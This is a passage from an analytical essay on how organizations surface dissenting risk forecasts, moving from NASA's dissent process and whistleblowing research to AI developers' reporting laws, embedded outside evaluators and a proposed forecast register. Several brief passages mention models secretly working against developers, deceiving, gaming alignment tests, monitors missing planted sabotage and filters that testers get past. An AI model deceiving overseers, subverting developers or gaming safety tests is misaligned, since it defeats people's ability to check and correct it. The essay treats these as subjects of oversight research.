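The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control NASA's technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA later gave engineering and safety staff lines of authority separate from those of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. A manager in Mulloy's position could no longer waive a launch restriction unless someone outside the project agreed.

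NASA also adopted a formal dissent process. A person who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a review. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing, then take the dispute to the next level of management and, if necessary, as far as the head of the agency. This makes it normal to go above one's superiors. During Columbia's flight, Rocha had kept his e-mail to himself because he did not want to bypass his.

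One shuttle flight shows the arrangement working. In November 2008, while Endeavour was climbing to orbit, a piece broke off a valve that regulated hydrogen gas. Endeavour was unharmed, but engineers worried that a fragment could damage the plumbing on the next flight, Discovery's STS-119 mission. At a readiness review on February 20, 2009, which lasted more than 13 hours, engineers and safety officials argued that they did not yet understand the danger well enough, and NASA postponed the launch. Engineers then tested what a loose fragment could do and found a better way to detect small cracks in the valves. Discovery took off on March 15 and returned safely.

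Unlike the managers before Challenger, NASA's leaders expected the people who wanted to launch to show that it was safe. They also avoided treating Endeavour's safe flight as proof of safety, a mistake earlier managers had made with the foam. The few weeks' delay gave NASA useful information, though the outcome does not show that the dissenters were right, because Discovery might have flown safely in February too.

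A later test was less encouraging. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and several of its thrusters failed as it approached. NASA and Boeing spent the summer debating whether the capsule could bring the crew home. Boeing was confident that it could, but in August NASA decided to send it back without a crew. It landed intact in September.

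The people who urged caution had prevailed, yet NASA's February 2026 investigation report was highly critical. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the failures of leadership and decision-making were more troubling than the faulty hardware. Staff still had a formal right to dissent, but not everyone felt free to use it, and some told the investigators that they had felt dismissed when they objected.

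### Why a low number of reports can be a bad sign

Many companies let employees report problems through a hotline or website, often anonymously. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million such reports from more than 1,000 American companies. Companies that used their systems more had less legal trouble afterward. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1% less paid in settlements, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*.

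More complaints can go with fewer lawsuits because the number of reports depends on both how many problems there are and what share of them people report. Suppose one company has 100 cases of misconduct and its staff report 60% of them, while another has 200 cases and its staff report 10%. The first company receives 60 reports and the second 20, so a board that took fewer reports to mean less misconduct would wrongly favor the second.

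Executives can easily mistake a lack of internal reports for a good sign. *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, published by NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, describes leadership teams that aimed to have no reports at all, a goal they could meet by not telling employees about the system. The article also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) instead interpreted a high number of reports as a sign that managers were trying to deal with problems early.

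Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines* also quotes the research as finding that companies used their reporting systems less if they were growing rapidly, had weak governance or internal controls, or showed signs of manipulating their earnings. This supports the idea that a low number of reports can be a warning, but it also weakens the case that reporting prevents lawsuits, because a well-run company may encourage reports and, for other reasons, give people less cause to sue. The difference in lawsuits is also small, about two fewer for a company with 50 pending.

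The reports concerned matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation. An engineer who gives the June release a 20% chance has no misconduct to report, so a hotline would not help much with contrary forecasts. But the point about low counts also applies to dissent. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration recorded disagreements about roughly a quarter of newly approved drugs. If another organization makes hundreds of equally hard decisions and nobody records a dissent, its staff are probably keeping their doubts to themselves.

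### Judging people by process or by outcome

Hotlines and dissent processes help the person who objects, but a company can also change what it holds managers and forecasters accountable for. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a judgment, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for whether it was right. US intelligence agencies have relied mostly on process accountability. A 2007 directive listed eight standards for analysts, such as describing how reliable their sources are. It listed accuracy last and noted that accuracy is hard to establish.

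Accountability for process and accountability for outcomes can both fail. People who answer for process may treat it as a ritual and focus on looking rigorous. People who answer for outcomes may copy one another's forecasts, expecting that they can't all be fired. They may also claim that a bad forecast was only early, or raise their average score by adding easy questions. At the food company H. J. Heinz, managers who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year changed the timing of shipments to produce those increases.

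Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without improving their judgment. Analysts punished only for missed threats will raise more alarms than equally skilled analysts punished only for false alarms. And if leaders act on a correct warning and prevent the disaster, the warning will look like a false alarm.

But Tetlock and Mellers also think outcome accountability can protect dissenters. Colleagues may criticize a dissenter's methods, but a record of correct forecasts can make up for the damage to the dissenter's career.

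In the earlier worked example, the manager avoids the engineers' forecast because a failure is worse for the manager if a warning is on record. Strict outcome accountability removes that motive by making the consequences of failure the same whether or not there was a warning.

Under process accountability, superiors might impose a penalty of 12 for a failure if the manager never asked the engineers, but only 4 if the manager asked and wrote down reasons for going ahead. At a 40% chance of success, continuing without asking is then worth −3.2 to the manager, and asking before continuing is worth 1.6. The manager will therefore ask, then go ahead with a project on which the firm expects to lose 8. Process accountability gets the forecast onto the record, but it changes the decision only if someone also checks whether the manager's reasons were good. The critics who expected analysts to treat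 a mandatory crowd forecast as a formality had the same concern.

### The forecasting tournament

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues compared the two kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They gave 1,850 people the same training and up to 137 questions on world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by June 2015. They randomly assigned people to be accountable for outcomes, for process, or for both equally.

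The outcome group received accuracy scores. The process group earned half its points for habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. Forecasters outside the experiment awarded the other half by rating how useful each person's written reasons were. The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and calculated Brier scores on the original scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

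| What people answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often a reader of their reasons changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The outcome group's score was 16% lower than the process group's. The gap grew during the tournament, which suggests that people held accountable for outcomes learned more from their mistakes. The gap was much smaller between individuals than between group averages, and on one of the two measures of individual accuracy it could easily have been due to chance.

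The process group wrote more persuasive explanations. When readers changed their forecasts, they became more accurate 85% of the time, and the improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. An engineer who has to convince a manager needs to be persuasive as well as accurate. The people who were accountable for both did almost as well as the better group on each measure, so holding people accountable for both may suit a company best.

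Another group was not held accountable for anything and did much worse, scoring 0.411. But Chang and colleagues did not choose its members at random from the same pool as the others, and gave them no feedback. They also acknowledged that different process rules might have worked better.

Nobody in the tournament had promised a result to a board or stood to lose a budget, so the experiment shows how accountability affects accuracy, but not whether it stops people from protecting themselves. Tetlock and Mellers cite earlier research in which accountability made people more defensive and more likely to persist with a failing investment. The tournament's questions also had clear answers within months. Very rare failures give a company few outcomes to judge forecasts by, so it has to rely mostly on process accountability. Some banks combine process and outcome accountability. They reward traders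 for profits within a risk limit and may fire a trader who exceeds it, even if the trade makes money.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the safeguards by how well the evidence supports them, starting with the best supported.

| Safeguard | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judging forecasters by outcomes, alone or together with process | Randomized experiment over ten months | More accurate group forecasts than with process alone |
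| Finding people who really disagree | Several short randomized experiments | Broader thinking and a less one-sided search for information |
| Risk officers with high standing | Correlation across 72 banking companies | Smaller extreme losses, perhaps partly because cautious companies appoint such officers |
| Well-used reporting systems | Correlation across more than 1,000 companies | Slightly fewer lawsuits, perhaps because the companies are better run |
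| Separate technical authority and formal dissent | Individual cases at NASA | A careful delay in 2009, but serious criticism after Starliner |
| A permanent devil's advocate unit | One organization | A correct warning in 2023 that had no visible effect |

Only the first two results in the table are causal, and both come from settings where nobody had an official forecast to protect. The bank study ranks above the larger study of reporting systems because it measured losses from risk-taking and compared companies with themselves over time. NASA's safeguards rank low because few tests of them have been documented, but they were designed for the situation where suppression is most likely, when an engineer raises doubts with a manager who has a schedule to meet. They could prove more useful than anything ranked above them.

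Tetlock and Mellers urged intelligence agencies to run cheap experiments on their own staff, and companies could run similar ones on how managers respond to contrary forecasts. A company with 200 projects could randomly choose half and require their managers to answer the engineers' forecasts in writing before spending the project budgets. After two years, it could compare how often managers in each half changed their plans and how much the late projects in each half had cost.

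## Which safeguards do AI developers have, and what is missing?

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer estimates a 12% chance of a serious incident within six months of a model's release. The executive who decides on the release has told the board the chance is 1%, and the company's rule is to delay any release with a risk above 5%. Nobody has broken a law or a policy, but the two disagree about the estimate that determines whether the company releases the model.

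The engineer's estimate can make a difference only if someone asks for it or the engineer volunteers it, and someone writes it down. It also has to reach a person other than the executive. The executive has to answer it in writing before the release, and it has to stay on file even if the executive objects. The laws, policies and outside reviews that apply to AI developers cover some of these steps well, but none covers them all.

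### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to give certain employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. The developer must send monthly updates on its response to whoever filed the report, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It may not punish covered employees for reporting dangers to the state's attorney general.

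The engineer's warning would therefore reach the directors even if the executive wanted to stop it. But the channel is for information that the developer has broken the law or poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident the engineer fears could be much smaller. The law also doesn't define how probable a catastrophe must be for the danger to be substantial, so an engineer who sees a 1% chance of one cannot tell whether it counts. Only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents are eligible to use the channel. The directors are briefed quarterly, which may be too late if the release is three weeks away.

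New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it does not create a reporting channel for employees. Employees would have to rely on the state's general labor law, which forbids retaliation against people who report a violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

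Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. A company with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months, tell the person who made it what the company is doing in response and why. Of the three laws, the directive comes closest to requiring a written answer, but it covers only reports of actual or suspected breaches. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The engineer could therefore argue that a 1% estimate made without analysis breaks the law, but that argument fails if the executive did the analysis and arrived at a different number.

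### Raising a concern at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) suits the engineer better than the laws do, because it covers any good-faith concern that a model could cause harm and does not require an accusation of misconduct. Its examples include inadequate safeguards and new risks from new capabilities.

OpenAI wants staff to discuss such concerns through normal channels first. Anyone who is uncomfortable with that, or thinks the issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous line. Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject. It can then escalate the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or leave the decision with the people already making it if it concludes they are the right ones.

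The review is meant to establish whether decision-makers have "sufficient information". That suits a contrary forecast, because the engineer needs the board to know about the 12%, not to agree with it. But OpenAI promises less to people with a safety concern than to people who report misconduct.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Aims for two business days | No target |
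| Check that the reviewer has no conflict of interest | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Formal investigation | If the allegation is credible | No |
| Update | Normally within 30 days | When the review ends |
| Reasons for the outcome | As openly as privacy and law allow | As far as Compliance thinks appropriate |

The most important gap is the lack of a check for conflicts of interest, because the experts who know a model well enough to judge the engineer's estimate may work for the executive who rejected it. Compliance could solve this by consulting someone from another team, but the policy does not require it to.

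OpenAI prohibits retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but "honest feedback or performance management" does not count. An engineer who gets a poor review after giving a warning would therefore have to show that the warning caused it. The policy also states that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is true, and it would be a fair reply if the board had considered the engineer's 12%, but not if it had heard only the 1%.

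### Safety cases and staged reviews

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants write safety cases. They are part of the ordinary process of approving a project, whereas a whistleblower channel is useful only when someone decides to complain.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behavior. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company also reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release.

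These reviews put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, and they happen before the decision, when a forecast can still change it.

OpenAI already makes some of the estimates that a forecast could contradict. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California law and the EU's code of practice, the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. Before deployment, it records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. If it has reasonable grounds to think the justification has been seriously undermined, it updates its report on models covered by the EU's AI Act.

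The engineer's 12% would fit naturally in the record of what could invalidate the decision. But OpenAI does not say that it collects estimates from staff who disagree, or that the people who write the safety case must respond to them. Those people usually want the project to go ahead, and they can leave out an objection without saying anything false. If the executive's staff write the case, the board may read 40 pages of good evidence for 1% and never learn that the engineer said 12%.

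### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In October the company announced that it had begun giving METR such access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), and said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But it cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

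In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will judge whether the company's own tests detect behavior such as deception. Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

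| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Like an employee's | Within an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Company's power over the report | Can require narrow redactions | Can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
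| Evaluator's protection | No veto by the company | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Can say if restrictions affected its conclusions |

These terms are clearly better than those of a year earlier. The contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required outside assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies still decided which non-public information METR could disclose. For its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR could at least reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended heavily on what was missing.

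An evaluator can make a contrary forecast without fearing for a promotion, but may not be able to pass on one made by an employee. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes the finding independently. This rule keeps casual or mistaken remarks out of public reports, but it works badly for forecasts. Apollo can test an engineer's claim that a safeguard failed, but no test can confirm that the engineer believes it has a 12% chance of failing after release. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to attest to something, but readers would not learn the number.

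Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and that Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. This arrangement helps because it gives the committee a source of information other than company leaders, including on unreleased models, which are the subject of much of the current disagreement.

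The companies can also delay publication of assessors' findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. That is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use. But a two-month delay would defeat the purpose of a warning against releasing a model next month, because the model could be released before the warning was published.

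Critics think the arrangements are too weak. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that limits on its access might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Apollo can publish those limits, which should at least keep people from taking an inconclusive result as reassurance.

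In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published a month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) raised the more basic objection that METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR has since published an estimate of Anthropic's progress that was less reassuring than the company's August report, so the ties did not prevent disagreement in that case. The comparison with banks still fails in one important respect, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

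Publication alone also doesn't oblige anyone to act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings "carry little weight in actual decisions".

### Where the engineer's estimate gets lost

The table follows the 12% estimate through each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Asks staff for a forecast | Takes it past the owner | Requires a written answer |
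|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Yes, for grave dangers and violations | Status updates only |
| RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| EU directive | No | Yes, for breaches | Yes, with grounds |
| OpenAI's policy on concerns | No | If Compliance escalates it | No |
| OpenAI's safety documentation | Official estimate only | If the authors include it | No |
| METR at Anthropic | METR makes its own | Yes, within redaction limits | No known duty |
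| Assessors at OpenAI | They make their own, on agreed questions | Partly | No known duty |

The biggest gap is in the first column. An engineer has to decide that a doubt is serious enough to report, find the right channel, and accept the consequences. Most people who think a risk is 12% rather than 1% will probably do none of this, because they are unsure and have no wrongdoing to report. Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 did ask for estimates, but its lowest option was below 50%, so the engineer and the executive would have chosen the same answer.

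Companies' official forecasts are often no more precise. Cotra observed in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that others can cleanly verify or falsify. If a company never states an official forecast, an engineer cannot contradict it.

### A forecast register for release decisions

A developer could close most of these gaps with a register of forecasts. It would work like this:

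1. Two weeks before a release review, a registrar from outside the release team sends about a dozen questions to 20 people. Some built or tested the safeguards. Others work on neighboring teams and have no stake in the release.
2. Each person privately states a probability for every question, before seeing anyone else's. The owner does the same.
3. The registrar shows the review and the board's safety committee the middle staff estimate, the spread and the owner's figure.
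4. If the middle staff estimate and the owner's figure fall on opposite sides of the company's limit, the owner must answer in writing before the release. The owner can still go ahead.
5. The registrar records what happened, including after releases that went well, and scores everyone.

In the example, the limit is 5%, so the owner would have to answer an estimate of 12% if half of the staff agreed with the engineer. An estimate of 3% would not require an answer, although it is three times the owner's. The owner therefore spends time only on disagreements that could change the decision. If each participant spends an hour on the questions, the staff time would cost between $1,000 and $10,000 at the hourly rates that Yagudin and colleagues used, which is small compared with the cost of a major release.

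The questions need to be precise enough for the registrar to look up the answers later. "If the company releases this version with these safeguards on March 1, will it have to withdraw the model or disable a feature for safety reasons by September 1?" is precise enough, but "Will the model be safe?" is too vague.

### Why scoring serious incidents takes too long

Suppose that serious incidents follow 10% of releases, the staff always forecast 12%, and the owner always forecasts 1%. The expected Brier scores are then 0.0904 for the staff and 0.0981 for the owner. The staff's score is better, but only by 0.0077.

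Luck can easily hide a gap that small. The owner's score is worse than the staff's by 0.206 after a release with an incident and better by 0.014 after a release without one, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.066 across releases. Averaged over n releases, the difference has a typical chance error, called the standard error, of 0.066/√n. The expected gap is twice the standard error when n is 294, so the company needs about 300 independent releases, which would take 30 years at ten a year. Even then, the observed gap would fall short of two standard errors about half the time.

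The scores after ten releases could badly mislead a board. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten would have led to a serious incident, in which case the owner would have the better record.

Another scoring rule, the logarithmic score, would be faster. It uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalizes people heavily for calling something nearly impossible when it then occurs. But the company would still need about 120 releases, which is far too many because the models and the people would have changed completely by then.

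The register should therefore mostly score events that happen more often and tend to come before a serious incident. These might include a test result above a set level, a filter that outside testers get past within two weeks, a monitor that misses planted sabotage, or a near miss during staff use. If such events happen 40% of the time, and the staff forecast 45% while the owner forecasts 15%, the expected gap in Brier scores is 0.06. The company then needs only about 96 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors, which takes eight releases at 12 questions per release.

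The real number would be higher, because answers about the same model are related. A weak model is likely to fail several tests at once. If the correlation between any two of these answers is 0.2, the company needs about 3.2 times as many questions, or 26 releases. But it could ask similar questions about training runs and new versions used only by staff, which are more frequent than releases.

OpenAI's work with Apollo could supply some good questions. Mowshowitz quotes one of the claims Apollo is assessing, that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use." Before Apollo reports, OpenAI's leaders and staff could each state the probability that Apollo will find an attempt. The pilot lasts four months, so they would have an answer fairly soon, and neither the staff nor the owner could decide it. If Apollo's access was too limited for it to tell, the registrar would cancel the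 question.

It helps to have outsiders judge whether forecasts came true, because test results can mislead. Cotra notes that developers report scores on alignment tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests. Someone who forecasts a good score and also controls the training could make the forecast come true without making the model safer.

Scores on frequent events cannot show who is right about a catastrophe. An engineer may be excellent at predicting which filters will fail but have no special insight into whether a failure would kill anyone. A good record gives the board a reason to take the engineer's argument seriously, but the board still has to examine it.

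### Lawsuits and leaks

After an incident, people suing the company could demand the register. A page showing that staff estimated 12% and the executive estimated 1% would be powerful evidence, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company never to create the register.

But employees already write such warnings in messages and e-mails, which plaintiffs can also request. A register would at least put the executive's reasons next to the warning. California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who answered the warning carefully before the release would find it easier to show good faith than one who had never asked. The register is also meant to leave executives who ignore warnings worse off.

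Legislators could also protect the register's forecasts from disclosure in lawsuits. Under a 2005 law, American hospitals can share certain analyses of medical errors with safety organizations, and patients who sue generally cannot obtain those analyses, though they can still obtain their medical records. A similar rule for AI developers could protect the individual forecasts but let courts see the owner's written answer. The board would still see everything, so a manager who ignored a warning would still have to explain that decision to superiors. However, people harmed by a model would find it harder to prove what the company knew.

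Leaks are harder to handle. A forecast that a major release will probably fail its safety review could move a company's share price, and the same worry limited Google's markets. A list of the safeguards that staff expect to fail would also help an attacker. The company could limit the register to people who can already see the release plans and, after the event, publish only the scores. But with fewer forecasters, it would be easier to guess who said what, and people on the same team would tend to share blind spots.

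### Gaming and false alarms

An engineer who wants to stop a release might believe the probability is 12% but report 60%. That adds 0.23 to the engineer's expected Brier score for the question, which is a large penalty, but someone who thinks a release is reckless may gladly accept it. Using the middle estimate limits the damage because one extreme answer among 20 barely moves it. The owner can also release the model after answering, so an exaggerated forecast can force an explanation but can't block the release. If more than half of the staff were willing to ruin their own forecasting records to stop a release, the board would have good reason to ask why.

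Staff forecasts may also be too optimistic, as Google's were. Many people at AI developers own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. The forecasters from neighboring teams hold the same shares, so including them does not solve this problem. Evaluators who own no shares could answer the same questions, and the registrar could show their estimates separately.

Another worry is that staff will raise too many alarms because nobody wants to be the person who said 1% before a disaster. The Brier score discourages this, perhaps too much. If the true risk is 10%, a forecaster who always says 30% will on average score 0.04 worse than the best possible score, while one who always says 1% will score only 0.008 worse. The penalty for overstating the risk threefold is thus about five times the penalty for understating it tenfold. The logarithmic score reverses the order, with a penalty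 of 0.116 for saying 30% and 0.144 for saying 1%. A company that fears disasters more than delays should therefore use the logarithmic score for rare events, or staff will gradually learn from their scores to keep their worries to themselves.

If every release drew a written objection, owners could also tire of answering, and their answers would become boilerplate. Critics of a similar rule for intelligence analysts expected the same problem. The company could raise the limit, but only after checking past releases to confirm that the objections had been uninformative.

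### Forecasts that change the decision

Suppose the board reads the 12% figure, orders a better filter and releases the model, and nothing goes wrong. The engineer seems to have raised a false alarm, even though the warning may have prevented an incident.

Making the forecast conditional on the release plan solves part of this problem. The engineer's 12% assumed the old filter, so if the plan changes to use the better filter, the registrar should cancel that forecast and ask for a new one. The engineer might then say 4%, and the registrar should score that estimate.

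But the company will mostly cancel forecasts by changing its plans when the staff are most worried, so the forecasts left in the register will mostly be about releases that worried them little. Those forecasts could show that the staff are well calibrated between 1% and 5%, but provide almost no evidence about whether their 20% forecasts are reliable. The board could test this by releasing some of the riskier models at random, but nobody should do that with a model that might cause serious harm.

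The company can check forecasts of more frequent events more safely. If the engineer also forecast that outside testers would get past the old filter, the company can let them try in a closed environment, even though no customer will ever use that version.
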